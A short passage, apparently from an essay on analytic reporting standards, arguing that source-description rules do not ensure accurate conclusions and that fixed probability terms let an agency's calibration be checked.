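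The directive requires agencies to review their reports against the standards, but a report can describe its sources perfectly and still reach a false conclusion. To test whether the standards improve accuracy, someone would have to compare the predictions in reports that met them with those in reports that didn't. The fixed probability terms at least make it possible to check calibration. If an agency has called 200 events "likely", between 110 and 160 of them should have happened, allowing for chance.
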